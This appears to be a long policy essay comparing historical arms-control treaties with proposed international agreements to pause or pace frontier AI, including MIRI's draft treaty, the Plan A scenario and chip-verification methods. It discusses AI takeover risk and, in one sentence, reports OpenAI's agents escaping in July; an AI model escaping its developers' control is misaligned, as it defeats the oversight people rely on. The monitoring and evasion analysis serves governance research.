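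A ban would have been easiest before either country finished testing. Satellites and radar could detect test flights, but once a missile was in its silo, the other side could not see how many warheads it carried. President Johnson had hoped to open arms talks in September 1968, but the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia that August stopped him, and the talks began under Nixon more than a year later. By then the United States had successfully tested deployable warheads, according to the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties*.

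Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to "stop where we are", with no missile defences and no MIRVs (missiles carrying several warheads that can each hit a different target). He warned that leaving a weapon out of the deal would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Nixon forbade him to present the plan. But Congress wanted a ban on MIRVs, so in April 1970 the White House offered one that it expected Moscow to reject. The offer required inspections on Soviet soil. It would have banned testing and deployment but not production, which would have suited the United States because it had already done much of its testing. The Soviet Union proposed banning production and deployment but not testing, with no inspections.

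The 1972 agreement therefore limited launchers but not warheads. It allowed the Soviet Union 2,347 launchers and the United States 1,710. According to a White House letter from that June, the United States had about 5,900 warheads and the Soviet Union 3,700. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told senators that the lead would last. The Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs in 1974 and added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. Over the next decade the two countries added 12,000 warheads between them, according to Atomic Archive's *Easing The Tensions*.

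Coe and Vaynman's trade-off doesn't explain this outcome very well. In Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), the arms control analyst Michael Krepon argues that a ban on test flights was feasible without inspectors, and that hard-liners in both capitals wanted freedom of action. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the implications "more thoughtfully". Krepon rejects this excuse because everyone involved could foresee the result. The US arms control agency had predicted in 1969 that the largest Soviet missiles could carry eight warheads each by 1978.

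Nixon had reasons to keep MIRVs. The Soviet Union was producing 200 to 300 new missiles a year during the talks, and many members of Congress opposed more defence spending. William Hyland, a close colleague of Kissinger, called the refusal to seek a ban a "truly fateful decision", but doubted that Nixon could have won over both the Pentagon and Moscow. Kieninger says nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would have accepted Smith's plan.

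The United States nevertheless gave up its best chance of a ban on MIRVs for a lead that lasted about six years from the first test. An American government that expects to stay ahead in AI could make the same choice, although its lead is probably much shorter. A limit on chips could also have the same gap as the limit on launchers, because better algorithms would let developers do more with each chip, just as MIRVs let each missile carry several warheads.

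### How the Soviet Union broke the biological weapons ban

In 1969 Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme and backed a British proposal for a worldwide ban. The Soviet Union agreed to support a treaty in 1971, but only without the provisions for verification, so the United States and Britain dropped them. Countries began signing the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975, according to the ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention*. Cross (2021) reports that the American negotiator later called it a "gentleman's agreement".

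The Soviet Union began a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme as it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The Atlantic Council estimates that it employed around 60,000 people. The programme could make tons of anthrax, smallpox and other agents each year, often in strains that resisted antibiotics.

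Western governments suspected a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention after a 1979 anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, but the United States and Britain didn't jointly confront Moscow about its whole biological weapons programme until May 1990. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme, took the official reply to a deputy foreign minister, who said he knew that "none of what is written here is true". The exchange appears in a book presentation from CISSM (2019), a research centre at the University of Maryland.

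Tens of thousands of people worked in the Soviet programme for years before foreign governments understood its scale. This is a reason not to rely on the common argument that secret AI projects could be detected because they need many staff, some of whom might talk. A large AI data centre is easier to spot than a laboratory, but a frontier project could need far fewer people than the Soviet programme and might finish in months.

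Inspections might not have solved the problem, because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons, and inspectors would have needed access to much of the drug industry. When officials discussed inspections again after 1991, the United States knew what the Soviet Union had done but still opposed routine visits, mainly to protect its own research on defences against biological weapons.

The United States could survive being deceived about the biological weapons ban because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A state that paused its AI development might have no such deterrent if a rival secretly reached superintelligence first. An unverified pause would therefore be riskier than the ban, which was already a bad bargain.

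### Why the Montreal Protocol worked

Companies once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 scientists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from harmful ultraviolet light. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs in 1987, and it took effect in 1989, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. The OECD reported in 1997 that 163 countries had ratified it, and every country has since joined.

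The largest CFC producers backed the Montreal Protocol only after they had found substitutes, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post *The success and failure of the Montreal Protocol*. The American company DuPont was well placed to sell the replacements, so a ban on CFCs could help its business. This makes the treaty a weaker example of sacrifice, but it suggests that people accept restraint more easily when they have another way to make money.

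The treaty also made staying out expensive. Members couldn't trade the chemicals with non-members, and poorer members received money and technical help, as the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* describes. Suppose giving up CFCs costs a country 3 and its foreign trade in these goods is worth 10. If it stays out, it loses its trade with members. If it joins, it bears the cost of giving up CFCs and loses its trade with non-members. Joining is therefore better once members account for more than 65 percent of that trade. Each new member raises the cost of staying out for the remaining countries and lowers their cost of joining. A study published by Routledge concluded that the trade rules contributed significantly to attracting members, though smuggling later became a problem.

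Countries still fought over how to measure what they were limiting. European governments wanted to cap production alone. In an oral history from ADST, which records the memories of American diplomats, a negotiator says Europe exported about 40 percent of its output. European companies could have met a cap by cutting exports, leaving importing countries with most of the shortage. Another proposal was to limit each country's use of the chemicals, calculated as production plus imports minus exports. An AI agreement could cause a similar fight, because a limit on chips owned and a limit on chips used for research would fall on different countries.

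AI developers have only partial substitutes for a more capable model. They can sell applications of existing models or build specialised systems, but a company that expects superintelligence to be worth trillions of dollars may not settle for these. Trade rules would also work better on smaller countries than on the United States and China, which have enormous domestic markets. The biggest difference is that making CFCs gave a country no military advantage over its neighbours, so other countries had no security reason to copy one that kept making them.

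### Do crises speed up agreement?

The Cuban missile crisis ended on 28 October 1962. In June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline between their capitals, and in August, a little over nine months after the crisis, they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. If an AI disaster had the same effect, governments might reach some agreement within a year.

But diplomats had been discussing a test ban since 1958, well before the crisis, so they already knew where they disagreed. The two results were also fairly easy to accept, since the hotline limited no weapons and the test ban left out underground tests. A shock may help governments finish a nearly complete deal or make a modest one, but the Cuban case doesn't show that they could design and verify a pause in AI development within nine months.

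Other crises, such as the confrontations over Korea and Berlin, led to no comparable agreements, and the invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed SALT while the United States tested MIRVs. An analysis in War on the Rocks found that rivals can reach arms control agreements in both tense and calmer periods. A crisis caused by a rival's attack gives leaders more reason to distrust each other than one caused by an accident. An accident that frightens both governments, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control, might therefore be more likely to bring them together.

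Vaynman thinks political change inside a rival state can also create an opening for an agreement. A government that is sure its rival will cheat won't negotiate. A new leader or a domestic crisis in the rival state makes the government less sure, even without evidence that the rival has become friendlier. Suppose the government gains 4 from a deal if its rival is honest, but loses 6 if the rival cheats without inspections and 2 if it cheats with them. The government would gain on average if the chance that its rival is honest were above 60% without inspections, or above about 33% with them.

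| Chance that the rival will cheat | Value of a deal without inspections | Value of a deal with inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −5 | −1.4 |
| 50% | −1 | 1 |

The deal is worthwhile only when there are both inspections and doubt about the other side's intentions. Vaynman's example is the INF Treaty. Reagan's advisers weren't sure whether the new Soviet leadership meant to cooperate, and Soviet advisers were studying Reagan's political troubles at home. This route to an agreement is more encouraging than waiting for a disaster, because leaders change fairly often. But governments can use a change of leadership only if someone has already developed inspections that both sides could accept.

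### What famous treaties leave out

Seven well-known agreements are a poor sample of attempts to limit technology, because historians write much more about treaties that governments signed than about proposals that failed. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union tried to limit anti-satellite weapons three times between 1978 and 1989 and failed each time. Anyone who looked only at signed treaties would overestimate the chances of a new one.

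Vaynman and Volpe reduce this problem by including failures, but they leave out technologies that improve weapons without being weapons themselves, such as electricity, microprocessors and manufacturing techniques. No international arms control agreement limits these technologies. Frontier AI resembles them in some ways, so even the full set of cases may make an AI agreement look easier than it is. Vaynman and Volpe add that states had little to gain from mutual limits on most of these technologies. If AI could escape everyone's control, states would have much more to gain from limiting it than they had from limiting electricity.

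Some restraint also never appears in a list of treaties. Vaynman points out that states that already expect each other to hold back may not need a formal agreement. A historian counting treaties would miss the United States' decision to give up offensive biological weapons in 1969, more than two years before the convention, and any weapon that several governments considered and quietly decided not to build. Researchers can't easily count decisions like these, because a government that holds back may never announce it, and outsiders may not know whether it was cautious or had just failed.

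## What would a workable agreement have to contain?

Negotiators have often reached agreements by leaving out whatever was hardest to check, as they did with underground nuclear tests. An AI agreement can't safely leave out much, because a single secret project might build superintelligence. Two groups have written detailed designs that try to cover everything important, but they disagree about whether AI should keep advancing.

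The stricter design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., November 2025) contains a draft treaty that would halt work towards superintelligence until researchers knew how to build it safely. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades.

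The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, released in July 2026, recommends a deal called Plan A, which would slow AI down but let it keep improving. Thomas Larsen, the lead author, wants the change to take perhaps a decade instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *AI 2040* presents the deal as a story, which Hamamoto (2026) summarises in detail in *What Is AI 2040?*. In 2029 the United States proposes cooperation and China accepts. Both countries declare their chips, admit each other's inspectors and pause all new training. Training restarts in 2030. Developers stop raising capability in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, and start again in 2040.

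| | MIRI's draft treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Large training runs, and research that makes general AI more capable | The speed of progress, with pauses in 2029 and 2035 |
| Who joins | The United States and China, then as many countries as possible | The United States and China, then countries with major AI projects or parts of the chip supply chain |
| Who decides | The United States and China together, each with a veto | Each country regulates its own companies while the others watch |
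| What members gain | Access to chips, and the right to keep running existing AI | Published research, and a share of the world's compute |
| What answers a violation | Diplomacy and sanctions, then disruption of the project | As a last resort, destruction of data centres built since the deal |
| How it ends | When researchers can build superintelligence safely | With a gradual return to faster development around 2040, or later |

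### What should the limits cover?

MIRI's draft measures a training run by the number of operations it uses. The last column below shows how long each run would take on 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip. A group of 16 is the largest anyone could keep without declaring it.

| Size of training run | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed | Up to a week |
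| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer reports the run in advance, uses approved methods, and gets written approval from American and Chinese inspectors | A week to two years |
| Over 10²⁴ | Banned | Over two years |
| Further training of an existing model, over 10²³ | Banned | Over ten weeks |

These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the 10²⁴ limit. Companies could keep running those models but couldn't make much stronger ones. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody can reliably predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do.

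Countries would have 120 days to move every group of chips larger than sixteen H100s into declared buildings, and would update their declarations every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals.

A limit on operations gets weaker as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, it falls a hundredfold in just over four years, and sixteen undeclared chips could then do in a week what would take them two years today. The draft therefore also bans research into better general training methods, more efficient AI chips, and ways of spreading training across unmonitored sites. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could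 interview many of them and protect whistleblowers.

Plan A takes almost the opposite approach to research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, explained on a Lawfare podcast that developers would publish nearly everything about how they train new models. Outside scientists could then spot dangerous methods. Companies in other countries could also catch up, which would make it harder for one company or president to control the most powerful AI.

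Publication would spread better algorithms too. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic predicted that researchers would eventually publish a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. Limits on data centres couldn't stop that. The project replied that Plan A includes serious attempts to slow algorithmic progress. Most gains would come from larger data centres, which governments can switch off. Another commenter pointed out that secrecy is also dangerous, because if only the American and Chinese governments knew of such a method, each could use it without the other finding out.

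This reply is only partly convincing. Regulators could stop a company from using a new method in a monitored data centre, but other people who had read about the method would still know it. People might also use ordinary computers to get round the limits. If production of consumer chips looked likely to double, the options under Plan A would include capping sales or redesigning the chips so that nobody could train AI on them, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

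Both designs also treat training new models as much more dangerous than running existing ones, which has become harder to defend. In August 2025, existing models didn't seem able to do much AI research by themselves, but Scher and colleagues warned that stronger models would need limits on their use as well, which would be more intrusive. A year later, Claude was leading about a quarter of the AI research at Anthropic. A treaty written now would have to specify what existing models may work on.

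### Who has to join?

Scher and colleagues estimate that even if the United States and China both paused, developers elsewhere might catch up in a couple of years. A long agreement therefore needs many more members.

The chip supply chain gives the two countries a way to recruit other countries. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, and two or three companies make most of the memory that AI chips need. Under MIRI's draft, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. Countries would have to join to buy them, much as the Montreal Protocol's trade rules made it costly to stay out. Non-members could still rent monitored chips abroad, unless members decided to stop that too.

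A country might also join, build chip factories with imported equipment, and then leave. To prevent this, the draft requires American and Chinese consent for every sale of chipmaking equipment, even between members. The two countries could also cap the world's yearly production of AI chips.

Taiwan is a special problem because China doesn't recognise it as a state. MIRI's draft borrows an arrangement from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan isn't a party to that treaty, but it says it is bound by the treaty's principles, and it lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities.

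The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write Plan A, thinks joint control of the chip supply would be easy because all the important companies are in the United States, China or countries that depend heavily on them (*Introducing Plan A*, Astral Codex Ten). Friedman replies in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have their own interests and would bargain for security guarantees, exemptions and access to technology.

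Friedman's view is more realistic. A government that can interrupt the supply of chips has little reason to cooperate unless it gets something in return. China would also have to trust several American partners to apply the rules fairly to both sides.

### Who settles disagreements?

In MIRI's draft, an Executive Council runs the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. The Council can act only if both agree, and either can veto decisions by the Council's technical body. If they disagree about a large training run, the run doesn't happen. This rule suits a halt because a deadlock leaves the ban in place.

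But the same rule could stop the Council from tightening the limits. The head of the technical body can lower a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both countries approve it. A government that wanted looser limits could refuse to approve the change, and the limits would weaken as algorithms improved. A better text might lower the thresholds automatically each year unless both governments agreed to keep them.

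Under Plan A, American regulators would supervise American companies and Chinese regulators would supervise Chinese ones, and everyone could see what the others allowed. This would leave each country more control over its own industry, but the plan has no fixed procedure for disputes. In one episode set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators consider it safe, while American regulators want to ban it. The US president and Xi Jinping argue and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban that also binds the United States.

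*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that agreements are supposed to replace this kind of bargaining. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a disputes procedure so that the result doesn't depend only on power. The essay doubts that Plan A could easily include one, because any procedure that suited the United States would probably not suit China. Two members can't break a tie, and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

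One author replied that they had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal, and that even a loose arrangement would improve on the present situation. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo compared Plan A to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. He imagines hundreds of officials in constant contact rather than a treaty that the two sides sign before going home.

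The wartime allies could both see their common enemy. American and Chinese officials might disagree about whether a new method was dangerous at all, and talking more often wouldn't necessarily settle it. Plan A could borrow MIRI's rule that disputed work stays banned until both countries approve it. Developers would lose some useful methods, but regulators' disagreements would be less likely to escalate into a crisis involving the two presidents.

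### How would the gains and losses fall?

Scher and colleagues accept that their draft agreement would end the American lead in AI. It would also mean forgoing useful technology, hurt companies and financial markets, and expose some sensitive information to inspectors. Governments could abuse their new powers, which include monitoring computing and tracking researchers. Scher and colleagues think the present course is more dangerous, because it could leave as few as one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

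According to Hamamoto, Plan A would give the United States 35 percent of the world's compute, China 20 percent and everyone else 45 percent. The American share would be 1.75 times China's, compared with about ten times today, according to IFP. American companies would also publish the methods that help keep them ahead.

Alexander thinks China would welcome such a deal because it is losing the race and would be better off with an enforced tie. That is also the best reason for American officials to refuse. Offering China less would make the deal easier to defend at home but give Beijing less reason to sign.

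Money could make up for some of the American loss. Plan A would use fees on compute and robots to pay every American adult a yearly dividend, starting at $45,000 in 2032 and reaching about $1 million by 2035. People in other countries would get an average of $1,200 at first and $9,000 by 2035, so the American payment would grow from about 38 times the foreign one to about 111 times. Plan A says this isn't fair and calls it "a concession to political reality". The sums depend on an economic model in which output grows about 50 percent in a single year, which James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute seriously doubts.

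China might not think it needs a deal. *Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that China leads the United States in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and many other technologies, so its leaders may not believe that trailing by eight months in AI would ruin them. One of Plan A's authors conceded that this would weaken China's reason to join, but replied that the United States would have more reason to want a deal if China were catching up. This suggests that agreement would be easiest if neither country had a clear lead and both governments thought they might lose.

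Ordinary users could lose some privacy. Plan A says that conversations with AI would stay private, but the essay argues that it guarantees this for very little of the world's compute. The essay describes caps of 100,000 H100s' worth of chips for consumer services that never store data and 100 billion for services without that protection. A Plan A author replied that surveillance would be worse under the alternatives, and that the plan would still work if much more AI use were private.

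### What happens after a violation?

MIRI's draft makes violations easy to define. Members would assume that anyone developing AI beyond the limits without approval was aiming for superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove the developer's intent. The Acheson-Lilienthal report took the same approach to uranium plants.

Members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means. Keeping chips in declared buildings would make disruption easier. The draft also mentions devices that would let the Executive Council switch chips off remotely. But the Council can't act unless the United States and China both agree, so it probably couldn't use these devices against either country, and each would have to rely on its own ability to stop the other.

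Plan A would give each country a switch that could destroy the other's new data centres, an arrangement called "mutually assured compute destruction", according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Kokotajlo supports the switch because compute would keep growing during the deal. If the deal collapsed, he roughly estimates that a race with 100 times more compute might go about ten times faster. Frightened governments might then fire missiles at each other's data centres, and he thinks using a switch would be less likely to start a war than missile strikes.

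If the United States and China didn't trust the switches, each could build its new data centres where the other could easily seize them, with the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada. In a crisis, the owner would destroy its chips before the other side could take them.

*Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that a country could use this threat for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy depended less on AI than America's, Chinese leaders might gain by destroying everyone's chips. An unstable American president might do it on impulse. A dangerous AI project also gives no signal as clear as a missile on radar, a problem MAIM shares. Friedman adds that Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, although either country could refuse.

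Kokotajlo is probably right that switches would be safer than missiles if the deal collapsed. But while the deal held, the switches would give each government a new way to threaten the other's economy in a dispute over Taiwan or trade. He says Plan A could work without them, but with more risk. Negotiators might therefore leave the switches out at first and limit the growth of compute instead.

Scher and colleagues face a similar problem. Their draft leaves existing chips in place, so members would have little time to respond if one of them cheated. If members dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a cheating member might need a decade or more to rebuild, but they would all lose the benefits of today's AI. Scher and colleagues are optimistic that good monitoring and a firm response would be enough without dismantling anything.

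### How would the agreement end?

MIRI's draft has no fixed end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a several-year record of success, experts agree on which methods work, and the world can monitor a single careful project. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Since the Council decides by consensus, either the United States or China could probably extend the halt by saying the conditions were unmet.

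Under Plan A, AI systems as capable as the best human experts would work on alignment during the pause that starts in 2035. Rodriguez and Cox report that the pause could continue past 2040 if the systems hadn't solved the problem by then. Scher and colleagues consider this approach a gamble, because such systems might be untrustworthy or unable to solve the problem. They also think a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially and still be too short.

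Plan A expresses some sympathy for a complete halt but expects it to collapse within about a decade. Developers would then resume racing, with less safety research behind them than under Plan A. Alexander notes that the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026 and that the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. An agreement with a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year would have a 57 percent chance of lasting the 11 years from 2029 to 2040, but only a 21 percent chance of lasting 30 years.

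Plan A could also end in a worse race, because more countries would have accumulated the chips and the banned methods needed for very fast progress, as Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues. The switches are meant to prevent this, but they would destroy only the chips. Which design is safer depends mainly on how long the United States and China could keep a deal going and how hard alignment turns out to be.

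### What are the chances?

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for the agreement the paper proposes. They suggest reaching it in stages, starting with less demanding transparency and confidence-building measures.

Five of Plan A's six authors have given estimates of its likelihood that range from 3 to 15 percent, according to Hamamoto. They consider a race at nearly full speed the most likely outcome, at 25 to 50 percent. Rodriguez and Cox put the likelihood of Plan A "or something like it" at 5 to 20 percent. The host of the Lawfare podcast said in August that Kokotajlo had raised his estimate for Plan A from 15 to 18 percent and lowered his estimate for a race from 30 to 20 percent after OpenAI's agents escaped in July.

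Lifland's median estimate is that Plan A, if governments tried it, would have a 72 percent chance of preventing an AI takeover, compared with 25 percent for a race. If these rough guesses are right, each percentage point of probability that moved from a race to Plan A would reduce the overall risk of takeover by almost half a point, which is a good reason to prepare for a deal even though one probably won't happen.

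Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he may regret having governments in the story do almost nothing important until the United States and China reach a deal. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, because Americans already want regulation and China would be more likely to join a system that was already working.

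## Could each side check that the other was complying?

MIRI's draft treaty and Plan A would both fail if inspectors didn't know where the AI chips were and what they were doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, split the problem into four questions:

- Did the chips do the work their owner declared?
- Did that work follow the rules?
- Do the declarations cover everything that known data centres did?
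- Does anyone have a large stock of chips that inspectors don't know about?

Inspectors can visit a data centre they know about, and engineers have made real progress on checking what its chips do. Nobody has an equally good way to show that a country has no other data centres. The checks also have to be affordable. Gan (2026) finds in *Agreements Have a Clock* that states can sustain cooperation if the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs no more than either state gains from cooperating.

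### Counting the chips

Each country would first declare its data centres and the AI chips in each one. The other would compare that list with the chip industry's records. Because few companies make advanced chips, inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. If they lost track of a factory's output, governments could halt production there.

Existing chips are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that public information links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78 percent, to the company that owns them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI tracks the largest data centres through satellite images and permits, and has found the buildings that house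 about 15 percent of the chips.

Sales records don't cover illegal transfers of chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100.) The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute. If China declared these chips when it joined an agreement, inspectors might find them easily. But American officials couldn't rely on export records to work out how many to look for.

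Inspectors would then visit the declared sites, count the chips and set up cameras to make sure none were removed. Scher and Thiergart also describe a way to locate chips remotely. Servers around the world would send a chip messages and time its replies. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply that takes a thousandth of a second must come from within 150 kilometres of the server. A military owner might prefer this to a visit because it would reveal only roughly where a chip was, but the chips would probably need better protection against tampering.

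Each side could use satellites to check the other's data centres without permission. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, compared company announcements with images of data centres in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates, and found inconsistencies at both. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may do much better. But the world probably has only about 300 to 1,300 data centres above 10 megawatts, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

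*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates chip registries, inspections, power monitoring and supply chain controls as highly feasible for a treaty. All four resemble what the International Atomic Energy Agency already does with nuclear material.

### What are the chips doing?

From outside the building, a chip that answers customers' questions looks much like one that is training a new model. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to tell them apart called compute accounting. The data centre keeps a log of what its chips did, and inspectors verify the log. The owner then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden training run. (A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour.)

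The lower the limit on training runs, the more accurate the log has to be. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Under MIRI's draft, the largest permitted training run is 10²⁴ operations, which would take about 280,000 chip-hours, or 4 percent of the month. To rule out a larger run, the owner would have to account for more than 96 percent of its chips' time, and unexplained hours add up across months and sites. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations, a forbidden run would occupy the whole data centre for almost four months, so a much less accurate log would be enough.

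Inspectors can verify the log by picking entries at random, running the same calculations again and comparing the results. They don't need to repeat much. If 1 percent of the entries are false, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The same model can give slightly different results each time it runs, so researchers have to work out how much variation to expect when no one is cheating.

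To rerun the work, someone needs the model and the data, which companies and armies don't want to hand over. The rerun would therefore take place in a small data centre that both countries trusted. Both would examine its hardware, and it would report only whether the results matched. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order", because each side has to be sure that the other hasn't tampered with the chips. That might be easier if both countries helped to design them. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses how to do verification research that both governments could trust.

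Inspectors also have to know that the log is complete. They could check this with network taps, which record the data passing between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record everything that enters or leaves a group of AI chips without needing a processor that both sides trust. Inspectors would still have to work out from the recordings whether the activity complied with the rules.

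Another approach, confidential computing, uses a sealed part of the chip that runs only approved code and hides the data. An inspector could use it to test a model without seeing its weights, and to confirm that the company was using the model it had submitted. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. The mathematics is sound, but the proof is only as trustworthy as the chip that produces it. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state.

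A cruder method is to restrict what the chips can do. Large training runs pass enormous amounts of data between thousands of chips, whereas answering users requires far less. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate freely with each other but give the group only a low-bandwidth connection to the outside. The group could still serve customers, but it would be almost useless for a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors wouldn't have to see any code. However, the chips could still run AI systems that do research, which is the activity that most worries many advocates of pacing.

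Scher and Thiergart were also optimistic about a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and compares the chip's memory with the declared work. In late 2024, they estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

By the second half of 2026, verification engineers had progressed to small pilots. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware company Amodo says it is building a system that reruns work from one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including the failures. These are the developers' own accounts, and one rack is far smaller than a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips.

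| Method | What it could show | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visits and chip counts | That declared chips are where their owner says | Ready, if governments allow access |
| Supply records | How many chips exist and who bought them | Usable, with gaps for older and smuggled chips |
| Satellite images | Large data centres that nobody declared | Usable for sites above about 10 megawatts |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost any violation | Ready, but of unknown effectiveness |
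| Limits on outside connections | That a group of chips can't join a large training run | Needs minor changes to existing equipment |
| Rerunning logged work | That the log is true | Small pilots |
| Network taps | That the log is complete | Small pilots |
| Security features in or beside chips | That the chips ran only approved work | Some exist, but a state might defeat them |

Baker and colleagues recommend combining methods so that one can catch what another misses. If three methods each had a 50 percent chance of missing a violation and failed independently, all three would miss it 12.5 percent of the time. But methods can also fail together. A government that can frighten its engineers into silence weakens both whistleblowing and interviews, so it makes sense to combine methods that rely on people with methods that rely on machines.

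### Which agreements could states verify?

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately chose assumptions that make verification difficult. They assumed that developers could spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms would rapidly increase what a given amount of compute could do. They also assumed that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover that work too.

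| What the agreement does | Could states verify it today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Shares knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender can tolerate some misuse | The same |
| Shares AI chips | Yes, if the sender can tolerate some misuse | The same |
| Pools resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detects and responds to AI emergencies in data centres | No | Maybe |
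| Regulates what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulates AI weapons | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

A pause or pacing agreement would fall mainly under the data centres row. One scheme that Harack and colleagues consider workable would put specialised monitoring hardware in every data centre and check the results in a facility that both sides had verified. They think it could be ready within a few years.

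The result is encouraging because it holds even under such pessimistic assumptions. But five years is too long if AI research is fully automated in 2028.

AI weapons are the hardest to check. A drone carries its AI on board, so inspectors can't check it by monitoring a data centre. They would have to examine the weapon itself, and an army won't want its enemy to learn how its drones choose targets. This conflict between transparency and security has obstructed many arms control agreements. A limit on frontier AI could still cover the data centre where an army trains its largest models, even if nobody could check what its drones did afterwards.

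Nuclear inspectors often had something simpler to measure. Under the INF Treaty, for example, they could use radiation to tell banned missiles from permitted ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no comparable test reveals a harmful AI system before it does harm. Inspectors can count chips and operations, but Baker and colleagues note that someone still has to show that limiting operations would reduce the danger.

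### Would inspectors be enough for now?

Choussat and Khoja think governments could check compliance without waiting for new technology. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), an essay for AI Frontiers, they propose "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. Inspectors could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They could also question employees and use AI agents to search the records for possible violations. Most of these records already exist. According to Choussat and Khoja, most AI companies even record what employees type and see on their screens.

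This would let inspectors enforce rules that they couldn't enforce by counting chips. They could see how long AI agents worked without supervision, how much compute a company used to run its own models, and which skills it was training them in. Choussat and Khoja think this could support many years of delay, during which the two countries could develop better tools.

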